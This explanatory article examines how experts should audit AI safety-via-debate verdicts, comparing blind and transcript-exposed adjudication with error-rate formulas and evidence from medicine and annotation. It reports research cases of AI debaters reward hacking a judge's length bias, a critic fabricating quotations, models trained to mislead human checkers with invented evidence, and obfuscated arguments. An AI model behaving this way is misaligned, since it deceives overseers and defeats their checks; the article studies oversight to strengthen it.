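# Should experts who audit AI debates answer the question themselves or read the debate first?

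## What does an expert do when auditing an AI debate?

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer alone. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge who usually knows less than either of them reads the exchange and picks a winner. An audit estimates how often the judge picks wrongly by having experts determine the correct answers to a sample of the same questions. The auditor must decide whether the experts work from the question alone or read the debate first, and that choice can change the estimate.

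### The debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game between two debaters. Both receive a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the transcript, which records everything both debaters said, and decides who won. The answer the judge chooses is the debate verdict. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains exactly what the other loses and has a strong incentive to expose the other's mistakes. During training, the verdict determines the reward, so the AI systems learn to do whatever wins.

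Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds better because it is warmer, but the first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to list every consideration for and against each destination, because the debaters pick out the one line of argument that decides the question. This depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

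Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. In the analogy, the judge is a fast algorithm. If it has to answer a question alone, it can handle only easy problems, the class P. If an AI system proposes an answer and the algorithm only checks it, it can handle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. If an opponent can then object, the answer wins only if the algorithm accepts it against every possible objection. Each further round adds another layer of this kind, and with enough rounds perfect players can settle anything in PSPACE, roughly the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Real debaters are imperfect and human judges aren't algorithms, and Irving and colleagues wrote that it was an empirical question whether people judge well enough for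 the scheme to work.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical case. One AI system writes a large change to a piece of software and a second challenges it. The dispute narrows from the whole change to one function, then to one library call, then to which version of that library the company has installed. The judge settles the dispute by looking up the version, without understanding the rest of the code.

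### How a verdict goes wrong without anyone noticing

When the judge of an AI debate names a winner, nobody present can tell whether the verdict is right. If somebody could, there would be little need for a debate. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says such methods are needed because people cannot check the AI's outputs directly.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained an AI model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the first model presented its solutions unopposed, its reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. A critic arguing the other side kept the judge reliable for much longer. But critics that could write at any length soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers, so the researchers had to impose a word limit. They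 could detect these failures because they had reference answers, which they kept out of the debate training, and without which the rising reward would have looked like progress.

Human judges also have weaknesses, and a debater's style can change their verdicts even when the evidence stays the same. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) took debates about detective stories with known culprits and rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for instance by adding jargon or padding. They did this equally often for the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect. Across 369 participants, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so this figure doesn't estimate how far ordinary debates mislead people.

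The hardest failure to spot is the obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false answer in which no participant can find the faulty step. A dishonest debater splits the claim into many smaller ones, nearly all of them true, so any single step the judge checks will probably hold up. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the error, because that would take more computation than either side has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say such arguments arose naturally in earlier debate experiments, and their own protocol deals with them only under certain assumptions about how the problem divides into parts.

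### The audit

One use for a failure rate is in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), UK AISI's outline of such an argument, requires that the trained system give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, and that so few errors could not add up to a disaster in the setting where the system works. Its conclusion acknowledges that the argument is not strong with current techniques. Part of the difficulty is that judges make mistakes. UK AISI argues that random mistakes should average out over many rounds of training, whereas systematic ones teach the system something false. An audit is one way to find out how many errors of either kind get through.

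The auditor draws a random sample of the debates the system has run, say 200 out of 10,000. Each sampled debate goes to an adjudicator, an expert who records an answer to the question, and the auditor compares that answer with the debate's verdict. If the two differ in 30 of the 200 cases, the disagreement rate, d, is 15%, and sampling error alone gives a margin of about five points on either side.

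But the auditor wants to know the true failure rate, f, which is the share of debates whose verdict is wrong. d is guaranteed to equal f in the sample only if the adjudicator never errs. Experts do err, and the correction to d depends on how often they err and on which debates. To measure that, an auditor can slip in some known-answer debates, whose questions have independently established answers.

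The adjudicator must not be a second judge. If the two had the same knowledge and the same ten minutes, a disagreement between them would say little about which was right. An adjudicator should know the field, have hours where the judge had minutes, and be free to run a calculation or a simulation or go to the library. The division of labour has a precedent in "sandwiching", an experimental design that Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, took up and tested. Non-experts try to get reliable answers out of an AI model that knows more than they do, and experts come in only at the end, to say how well the non-experts did. (In their own trial Bowman and colleagues did without the experts and used test questions that already had answers.)

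Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran something close to a full audit in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, though they didn't call it that. Human debaters argued over questions about a short story. The judges saw only the arguments and a few quotations from the story, and they lost points for every extra round they requested. The answer key came from an existing dataset whose annotators had read the story with no time limit and no debate. The researchers kept only questions on which all of those annotators had agreed with the key. The judges' answers matched the key in 84% of debates, a measured failure rate of 16%.

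Several careful readers with unlimited time had agreed on the answers in this blind key. But after arguing the questions out, the debaters, who had also read the stories, rated about 10% of those answers as arguable and another 3% as probably or definitely wrong. From these ratings, Michael and colleagues estimated that even an excellent judge would match the key only about 92.5% of the time. Some of the 16% disagreement between the judges and the key may therefore come from mistakes in the key.

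### What the adjudicator sees

An auditor can choose how much of the debate record to show the expert. At minimum, the expert sees only the question and writes an answer from scratch. Somebody must then decide whether that answer matches one of the debaters' answers, and it may match neither. Showing the expert the debaters' answers removes this step and makes the task easier, because the expert only has to choose between them. When the two debaters defend opposite answers, seeing both doesn't reveal which debater won.

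Some debates have only one candidate answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies a format in which one AI system proposes a solution and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. An adjudicator who sees the solution therefore already knows what the proposing system believes.

The verdict is a stronger hint because it shows what another person or model concluded after hearing both sides. It comes without reasons, but it can anchor the expert, which means shifting them toward an answer they saw beforehand, whatever the reasons given for it. An auditor can nearly always withhold the verdict without any drawback, even from experts who read everything else.

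The last item is the transcript, which contains both answers and the arguments for them. An answer alone can sway the expert toward it without giving them anything to check. An argument may contain a fact the expert had forgotten or a calculation worth repeating, but it may also contain a convincing error.

Experiments with a single AI adviser, and no debate, suggest that seeing an AI system's answer affects people differently from reading its explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a test in which participants first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer, then saw its explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who saw only the AI system's prediction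 relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Those who also read an explanation relied on the prediction more often overall and did no better. Neither result applies directly to debate transcripts, because a debate includes an opponent, but both are a reason not to assume that more text leads to better answers.

Research on debate has long varied what the judge sees in much the same way. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared AI judges that answered directly, judges that heard one adviser and judges that heard two debaters. Elasky and colleagues added a condition between the first two, in which the judge sees a proposed answer with no defence of it. In two of their five pairings of AI models, judges checked the proposed answer far less often once a critic had spoken, and summarised the critic's claims instead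 of verifying them. This is a concern for anyone planning to give transcripts to adjudicators.

An expert can audit a debate under two basic protocols. In blind adjudication, the expert answers the question without seeing the transcript or the verdict, but usually sees the candidate answers. In exposed adjudication, the expert reads the transcript before answering. Answer-first adjudication combines the two. The expert records a blind answer, then reads the transcript and may revise the answer, and the auditor keeps both versions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used the same order in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, questioning judges before and after they read the debates.

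### One question under both protocols

Here is an invented physics question as an example. Two identical light cans, one full of water and the other of solid ice, start from rest and roll down a short ramp without slipping. Which reaches the bottom first?

A can of water rolls down a slope faster than a can of ice. The ice has to turn with its can, and a rolling solid cylinder puts a third of its energy into spinning. The water mostly doesn't turn with its can, so nearly all of the energy goes into forward motion and the can accelerates almost 50% faster. The first debater makes this argument. The second argues for the ice, because water rubs against the wall of the can and loses energy to heat through friction, while ice doesn't. The first debater replies that in a two-second run the friction affects only the outer millimetre or two of the water. The judge has an intuition for friction but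 not for rotational energy, and picks the ice.

Under the blind protocol, a physicist receives the question and the two candidate answers. She works out the energies and writes "water". The auditor sees that this differs from the judge's verdict and correctly counts a failure. But she has forty questions to answer, and late in the afternoon she might rely on the same intuition about friction that misled the judge. If she then writes "ice", her answer matches the verdict and the auditor misses the failure. If the judge had picked water, the same mistake would have led the auditor to count a failure that never happened.

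Under the exposed protocol, the expert also has the transcript. Even if she is tired, she reads that a third of the energy goes into spinning, recognises the point at once and answers "water". But the transcript could also mislead her. A physicist who would have answered correctly alone might read a page on viscous losses and begin to doubt herself. That is unlikely with rolling cans, but it is a real possibility on a question at the edge of her field where the honest debater's reply was weak or missing. She would then err in the same direction as the judge, because the same page had misled them both, and the audit would record an agreement.

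Defenders of blind adjudication hope to keep the expert's answer independent of the transcript, since an expert who has not read the debate cannot fall for anything in it. The expert and the judge may still share a wrong intuition, however. Defenders of exposure hope that reading the debate will make experts better informed. In the software example, a blind reviewer has to search the entire change for a bug that the critic found in minutes, and may well miss it. An exposed reviewer can go straight to the library version and check it.

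No published experiment appears to have compared the answers of experts who read an AI debate first with those of experts who answered the same question without reading it. Most of the evidence on which approach works better comes from lay judges of debates, data annotation and medicine.

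## How does each protocol distort the measured failure rate?

The disagreement rate counts the expert's mistakes along with the judge's, and it misses any mistakes they both make. The size of the distortion therefore depends on which debates the expert gets wrong as well as how many.

### What the disagreement rate contains

Take questions with only two possible answers. Let a_F be the expert's error rate on debates whose verdict was wrong, and a_C her error rate on debates whose verdict was right. A share f of the debates have a wrong verdict. On these she disagrees with the judge whenever she is right, which happens in a share 1 − a_F of cases. When she is wrong she must agree with the judge, because there is only one wrong answer to give. On the remaining 1 − f, where the verdict was right, she disagrees only when she errs. So

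d = f(1 − a_F) + (1 − f)a_C

(With more than two possible answers, the judge and the expert can both be wrong and still disagree, so fewer failures go unnoticed.)

Suppose, for now, that a blind expert's chance of a mistake is the same whether the verdict was right or wrong. Then a_F and a_C are both equal to a single error rate, e, and the formula shrinks to

d = f + e(1 − 2f)

As long as fewer than half the verdicts are wrong, d is larger than f, and the auditor will think the debates fail more often than they do. An auditor who knows e can reverse the calculation:

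f = (d − e)/(1 − 2e)

In a made-up example, an auditor checks 1,000 debates, of which 100 have a wrong verdict, so f is 10%. Blind experts get 15% of the questions wrong. Exposed experts get only 2% wrong where the judge was right, because the winning arguments were sound and helped them. Where the judge was wrong, exposed experts get 60% wrong, because the arguments that misled the judge misled them too.

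| Protocol | Failures caught (of 100) | Failures missed | False alarms (of 900) | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 85 | 15 | 135 | 22% |
| Exposed | 40 | 60 | 18 | 5.8% |

The exposed experts make fewer mistakes here than the blind experts, 78 in 1,000 questions compared with 150, and their disagreement rate is closer to the true failure rate of 10%. But 60 of their 78 mistakes fall on the failures, the cases the auditor is looking for. The blind experts' disagreement rate of 22% is much too high, but it is easy to correct using their 15% error rate: (0.22 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.30) = 0.10.

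Exposure can make debates look either better or worse than they are. With these error rates, the exposed experts' false alarms outnumber the failures they miss when f is below about 3%, so the disagreement rate is higher than f. Above that point, it is lower than f. The disagreement rate rises by only 3.8 points for every 10-point increase in f, so an auditor would measure 3.9% for a system that fails 5% of the time and 9.6% for one that fails 20% of the time.

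The same crossover appears when AI models grade other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader that passes 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. The grader's raw scores are too high for models whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for models above that.

### Answer keys that borrow from what they check

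The 60% is made up, but an experiment in data annotation shows how large this kind of effect can be. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 2025) recruited 410 annotators to tag quotes from recorded community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. In the main comparison, five people tagged each of 200 quotes, and a theme entered the answer key if at least three of the five chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others first saw the themes that an AI model suggested.

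Schroeder and colleagues then graded the models against these keys using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses themes or adds superfluous ones. Llama 3.1 scored .44 against the unaided key and .79 against the key made by people who had seen Llama's suggestions. GPT-4's score likewise rose from .47 to .79. The models' labels were identical in both comparisons, so the increases came from the change in answer key.

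Some of that gain may be genuine, since a suggestion can remind an annotator of a theme she overlooked, and on an interpretive task nobody can be sure which key is better. But the shifts were big enough to change conclusions. The theme "basing decisions on data" applied to 4 quotes in the unaided key and to 19 in the key made with GPT-4's suggestions. The annotators were crowdworkers, and Schroeder and colleagues say that specialists might react differently. The annotators also saw only one set of suggestions, with nobody arguing against it. An expert who reads a debate transcript sees arguments for both sides, but the more convincing side is usually the one the judge picked, so the transcript may pull the expert toward the judge's answer.

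Medical researchers call this problem incorporation bias. They measure a new test's accuracy by comparing its result, the index test, with the best available diagnosis, the reference standard, and the bias arises when the index test forms part of the reference standard. In a debate audit, the verdict is the index test and the expert's answer is the reference standard. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, a review of police methods for recognising drugged drivers, gives the example of researchers testing whether a hand X-ray predicts that a broken finger will need surgery. If they check the predictions against whether patients had surgery, the X-ray will seem more accurate than it is, because the surgeons looked at it when they decided whether to operate. All three police studies had the same flaw, because a roadside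 sobriety test served as both the index test and the reference for impairment.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* distinguishes this from diagnostic review bias, in which the person reading the reference test knows the index result and may search harder for disease because of it. Telling an adjudicator the verdict invites this second bias. Giving her the transcript without the verdict is slightly different, and resembles giving the reference panel the X-ray film that the first radiologist read. The panel doesn't know what he concluded, but a shadow on the film can mislead them as well as him.

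In medicine, the rule is that the people who set the reference standard should not know the results of the test being evaluated, called the index test. QUADAS-2, a widely used checklist for bias in diagnostic studies, includes whether they worked "without knowledge of the results of the index test", according to *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2*. STARD 2015, which lists 30 items that such studies should report, includes whether the test readers were masked, according to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*. The *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* add that the risk of bias is greatest when the reference standard needs subjective interpretation, and that this bias makes the index test look too accurate. In an audit, it makes the measured failure rate too low.

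Researchers often break the rule. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviewed 18 studies of a blood test for infection in newborns, only two of which gave information about masking. In ten, the reference standard included a rival blood test that the same study was assessing. One reason researchers break the rule is that a good doctor would often want to see the forbidden information. *The REFER (REFer for EchocaRdiogram) protocol*, a plan for a study of heart failure, had its expert panel decide first without the patient features that made up the diagnostic rule under test. The panel was then shown those features and asked whether they made a difference.

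### Correcting a blind audit

The blind correction needs a value for e, and the estimate is sensitive to small errors in that value. In the example, the auditor believed e was 15%. If the experts actually err only 12% of the time, the disagreement rate will be 19.6%, and the formula will give a failure rate of 6.6% instead of 10%. Each point of error in e shifts the estimate by a little over a point. That may be tolerable when the true rate is 10%, but when it is 1%, the same three-point error produces an estimate of minus 3.2%.

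Negative rates do turn up in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examined AI systems that recommend products, some of which don't exist in the catalogue. The study used an AI judge to spot the invented items and then corrected for that judge's errors. For one film catalogue the researchers had only three known examples of invented items with which to measure those errors, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. (The people who labelled the known examples had also seen the AI judge's verdict on the form, so even the calibration was partly exposed.)

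Debates with known answers give the value of e, provided the expert can't tell them from the other debates. A blind expert doesn't read the debate, so questions with known answers are enough. To create debates with known answers, Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. They then assigned each debater one statement from a pair. Mathematics problems with reference answers are another source.

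It is hard to find known-answer questions that are difficult enough. Somebody has already managed to answer each of them, while the questions an auditor most wants to check may be unsettled. Carro and colleagues chose topics unfamiliar to the public, but a specialist would probably find many of them easy. If experts err on 12% of the known-answer questions and 15% of the audited ones, an auditor who uses the 12% figure will report a failure rate of about 13% when the true rate is 10%.

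Still, e is much easier to work with than anything in the exposed protocol, because it depends on the experts and the questions, not on the debaters. If a company retrains its AI systems and they become twice as persuasive, a blind expert will make the same mistakes as before, since she never reads what they wrote. The auditor can keep using last year's e as long as the questions and the experts are of the same kind.

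### Correcting an exposed audit

An exposed audit can also be repaired, if the auditor knows both error rates. Rearranging the first formula gives

f = (d − a_C)/(1 − a_F − a_C)

and in the example (0.058 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.60 − 0.02) = 0.10, which is exactly right. Epidemiologists have used this correction since Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for AI graders. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to an AI classifier that decided whether points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On pairs with known answers, the classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers used those rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. None of the known pairs came from two human reviewers, so for those comparisons they had to assume that the error rates carried over. They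 call this plausible but untested.

In a debate audit, a_C is fairly easy to measure because most debates end with the right verdict. Measuring a_F requires debates on known-answer questions in which the judge picked the wrong side. If verdicts are wrong 10% of the time, 100 known-answer debates will contain about ten such debates. If the experts miss six of the ten, sampling error alone leaves a_F anywhere between about 31% and 83%, and the corrected failure rate between 6% and 25%.

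The obvious remedy is to collect extra failures, and Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, did something close to this. Three physicians checked an AI judge that flagged overconfident medical advice. The first two batches contained too few responses that the physicians considered unsafe to show how many the AI judge was catching. Afrasyab therefore added 72 responses from situations likely to produce unsafe advice, such as cases with clinical details removed, and chose them without looking at the AI judge's labels. That last precaution is important. If an auditor gathers known failures by looking for verdicts that experts disputed, the collection will contain the failures experts notice, and a_F will come out too low. (The AI judge turned out to catch every unsafe response and to flag 45% of the safe ones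 as well.)

Extra failures can also change how people behave. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied people looking for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, students missed 51% of the cancerous cells. A second experiment, on a commercial labelling platform, mixed ordinary images with known-answer images on which the 290 participants received feedback. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the ordinary images, but the researchers varied their share of the known-answer images. When that share was also 20%, participants missed between 35% and 40% of the cancerous cells in the ordinary images. When it was 50%, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms.

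Something similar could happen to an exposed expert who can tell, or guess, which side won. If she has learned that the judge is nearly always right, she may stop looking hard for failures. Calibrating her on a set with many failures would then overstate the share she catches in the real audit. A blind expert can't develop this habit, because she doesn't know what the judge decided.

Measuring a_F on manufactured failures is also unreliable. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 357 errors in real scientific papers and counted how many each AI reviewer found. On average, nearly every system found more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. Debates with a clumsy planted falsehood would likewise produce a low a_F, which would be a poor guide to failures in which a capable debater fooled the judge.

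Even a perfect measurement of a_F goes out of date. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024), people checked a model's answers to questions about a long passage. They had the passage but only three minutes per question, and the model gave an argument for each answer. People accepted 41.0% of the model's wrong answers before it was trained with a reward designed to imitate human approval, and 65.1% afterwards, although the model had barely become more accurate. It had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions. On programming tasks, where people had ten minutes and could run the code, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

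The participants were in a hurry and faced a single AI system with no opponent, so the percentages don't carry over to experts reading debates, but they can illustrate the effect on an audit. If the true failure rate stays at 10% and a_C at 2% while a_F rises from 41% to 65%, the disagreement rate falls from 7.7% to 5.3%. An auditor who corrects it with the old a_F will report a failure rate of 5.8%, and may well conclude that training has nearly halved the number of failures, when they are just as common but harder to detect.

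Mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues showed that an opponent helps, at least when the judge is an AI. But it helped less when the judge was weaker, and with that judge the critic began fabricating quotations from the solution it was attacking. So the auditor would have to measure a_F again after each substantial round of training.

Mismatched error rates distort the result especially badly because the correction divides by 1 − a_F − a_C. In the example this divisor is 0.38, so an error in the numerator grows by a factor of 2.6. In the blind protocol the divisor is 0.70 and the factor is 1.4. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an extreme case from a comparison of two AI models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than the other model, but an AI judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models'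 scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3 than for the other model, and the correction magnified the difference.

### Mistakes that blind experts share with the judge

The blind formula assumes that an expert is equally likely to err whatever the verdict was. Keeping the transcript from her removes one reason this assumption might be false, but it can still be false because questions that are hard for the judge are often hard for the expert too.

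Suppose that 80% of the questions are easy. The judge gets 5% of these wrong and the expert 7.5%. On the other 20%, the judge gets 30% wrong and the expert 45%. Within each group, the two make their mistakes independently. Averaged over all the questions, f is still 10% and e is still 15%, but the disagreement rate is 19% instead of 22%. The blind correction then gives a failure rate of 5.7%, which is too low by nearly half even though the auditor used the right value of e.

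This is because the expert and the verdict disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. If b is the share of debates on which both err, then d = f + e − 2b. With f and e fixed, each additional shared mistake therefore removes two disagreements, one caught failure and one false alarm. Here b is 3%, twice what it would be if difficulty played no part. The expert errs on 30% of the debates with a wrong verdict and 13% of the others, so her a_F and a_C differ even though she hasn't read the debates.

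In principle, an auditor could estimate the failure rate separately for easy and hard questions. But most failures are on hard questions, where e is close to 0.5. The correction then divides by 0.1, which multiplies any error in the inputs by ten. The auditor could instead measure a_F and a_C separately for blind experts too, using the full formula and a supply of known failures. These values should at least stay accurate for longer than those for exposed experts, because persuasive writing doesn't affect blind experts, but they will shift if the judge starts failing on a different kind of question.

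Ambiguous questions also distort the measured failure rate. If a question can reasonably be read in two ways, the judge and the expert may agree on an answer that the question's author would reject, or disagree when neither has made a mistake. Differences in what counts as an error can outweigh all other effects. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study that ran one automated checker on the same 100 AI-written clinical notes under two definitions of an error and got rates of 35.2% and 9.1%. In another study it cites, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. An auditor needs to define a wrong verdict before deciding whether experts should read the debate first.

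Adding experts does not always help. If each exposed expert misses 60% of failures, a majority vote of three will miss 65%, even if their mistakes are independent, because voting strengthens whichever answer is more common. When individual students in Epping and colleagues' study missed 51% of the rare cancerous cells, groups of seven missed more.

Statistical models can estimate error rates without known answers. The best known, by Dawid and Skene, dates from 1979. Several people answer the same questions, and the model infers each person's error rate from the pattern of agreement. Someone who often disagrees with the rest is probably unreliable, and an answer on which reliable people agree is probably right. The standard version assumes that people's mistakes are independent given the true answer. If one argument misleads three experts into the same wrong answer, the model will therefore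 count their agreement as strong evidence that the answer is right.

The clearest evidence of how often judges share errors comes from panels of AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences, each with labels from 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. By Kohli's measure, the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges who agreed would almost always have been right. Dawid and Skene's method and similar ways of combining votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers. Human annotators also shared errors, but they did better on the same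 measure, with the equivalent of four to six independent votes across three datasets.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found even stronger dependence when they asked one model the same question several times, with correlations between errors of .66 to .97. Formulas that assumed independence typically missed the panel's accuracy by eight or nine percentage points. Because the researchers had the right answers, they could measure the correlation and allow for it, which reduced the typical gap to less than one point. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports strong correlation in repeated judgments by all seven models tested, enough to invalidate the standard calculation. Experts who trained in the same field and read the same transcript could also easily make the same mistakes, even though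 they aren't copies of one model.

Rechecking only the disagreements removes false alarms but finds none of the missed failures. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 31 cases in which GPT-4o had contradicted the official labels and judged the labels wrong in 13. On that basis it could have raised the model's accuracy to 91%, but it did not, because it had not checked the cases in which the model and the annotators agreed and might both have been wrong. In the example of 1,000 debates, a flawless second panel that reviewed every disagreement would confirm 85 failures after a blind audit and 40 after an exposed one. Finding the rest requires checking a sample of the agreements, where about one in 52 is a missed failure in the blind audit and one in 16 in the exposed one.

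An auditor who can't estimate a_F precisely may have to accept a range for the failure rate. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) takes this approach for medical tests. One of its assumptions is that when the reference standard is wrong, the tested result is more likely to be wrong than right. This suits exposed adjudication well, and in an audit it means that at least half of the expert's mistakes fall on debates the judge also got wrong. It then follows from the relation between d, f and b that the failure rate lies between the disagreement rate and the disagreement rate plus the expert's overall error rate. The exposed experts in the example err on 7.8% of all questions, which the auditor could measure on an ordinary mix of known-answer debates without collecting extra failures. Their 5.8% disagreement rate would then put the true failure rate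 between 5.8% and 13.6%.

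## How far do experts move toward an answer they have been shown?

An expert who reads a debate transcript sees the debaters' answers along with their arguments, so if she changes her mind, it is hard to tell which caused the change. Medical researchers can isolate the effect of the answer by showing a doctor another doctor's diagnosis, without the reasoning behind it, and measuring how far her own diagnosis shifts. The nearest equivalent in an audit is an adjudicator who knows the verdict but has not read the debate.

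Even a modest shift toward the verdict would make an audit badly understate the failure rate. In the earlier example, blind experts disagreed with 220 of 1,000 verdicts. Suppose that experts who know the verdict drop a fifth of those disagreements, leaving 176, or 17.6%. An auditor who applies the blind correction with an error rate of 15% will then report a failure rate of 3.7% when the true rate is 10%. Going along with a verdict removes a disagreement whether the verdict is right or wrong, so the debates will look better than they are unless some experts react against what they see.

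### Second opinions on skin biopsies

The best measurement of this shift comes from a randomised trial by Elmore and colleagues (2022), *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*. The researchers asked 149 dermatopathologists, doctors who diagnose skin disease under a microscope, to each sort 18 biopsies of moles and suspected melanomas into five classes, from benign to the more advanced invasive melanomas. The doctors received the same slides again at least a year later, and UCLA Health's *Want a second opinion?* reports that they weren't told they had seen them before. For a random subset of the cases, the researchers now showed them a diagnosis by another qualified dermatopathologist. For the rest, they said that no earlier diagnosis was available.

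That second group of cases is essential because pathologists often change their own diagnoses on a second look, and some choose a more severe class without any prompting. When the doctors saw a diagnosis more severe than their own first one, they were 1.52 times as likely to switch to a more severe class as when they saw none (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 1.73). When they saw a milder one, they were 1.38 times as likely to switch to a milder class (1.19 to 1.59). Joann Elmore, who led the trial, told The Hospitalist (2022), a medical news outlet, that the larger effect of more severe diagnoses fits doctors' worry about missing something.

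The diagnoses shown were genuine, but for each case the researchers picked one that differed from the pathologist's own first reading. No pathologist saw a colleague confirm her reading, which would happen often in ordinary practice. Whenever her first reading was correct, the diagnosis she saw had to be wrong. The trial therefore gives a good estimate of how strongly a colleague's diagnosis sways pathologists, but it can't settle whether seeing one makes them less accurate overall, because that also depends on how often the colleague is right.

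The cases that doctors first diagnosed correctly matter most to an auditor because they bear on the misleading rate, the share of right blind answers that exposure makes wrong. The Hospitalist reports that in these cases, seeing a more severe diagnosis made doctors 1.96 times as likely to change to a more severe one, and seeing a milder diagnosis made them 1.37 times as likely to change to a milder one. The ratios were 1.46 and 1.32 for cases they had first got wrong, so doctors who started out right were not visibly harder to sway. The 1.96 doesn't prove that right answers are especially easy to change, because its confidence interval runs from 1.31 to 2.93. Doctors may also rarely change a correct reading to a more severe one on their own, in which case a few extra changes would produce a large ratio. If 10% of correct readings would have become more severe anyway, a ratio of 1.96 means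 that nearly 20% did so after the doctor saw a wrong diagnosis.

Before the trial, 31% of the doctors said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all, and the other 69% said they were only somewhat influenced. Both groups moved down about equally often. Those who denied any influence had a lower ratio for moving up, 1.29 compared with 1.64, but the difference was not statistically significant. An auditor is therefore unlikely to find resistant experts by asking them. More than 60% of the doctors also said they preferred to have the first report when giving a second opinion, so experts may well ask for the information that sways them.

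Kathleen Kerr, the trial's senior author, suggested in the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis* that the effects were large because these biopsies are so hard to diagnose. Pathologists often reach very different conclusions about the same sample. Experts would presumably be influenced less on easy questions, which don't need a debate to settle them.

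### How an answer changes a judgment

An expert who has seen an answer may look less carefully for evidence against it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which Yan Chen and colleagues tested this with eye-tracking cameras. Ten specialists read 60 screening mammograms alone, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. In the 14 cases where the tool missed the cancer, the median share of cancers the readers caught fell from 71% to 39%.

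Their eye movements changed much less. On the missed cancers they fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Such small differences are unlikely to explain the whole loss. More probably, readers often looked at the cancer but decided not to report it because the tool hadn't marked it. That would mean they wanted more evidence before contradicting the answer they had been shown. But the readers didn't always follow the tool. When it had marked something harmless, they correctly dismissed the case 39% of the time, up from 21% in the first round. A general reluctance to raise alarms in the second round would fit both results. The study can't separate these explanations, because it had only ten readers and a set of cases deliberately full of AI errors.

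In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI system's estimate and its markings of individual cells on the screen. Their second estimates resembled a weighted average of their own first estimates (weight 0.55) and the AI system's (0.44).

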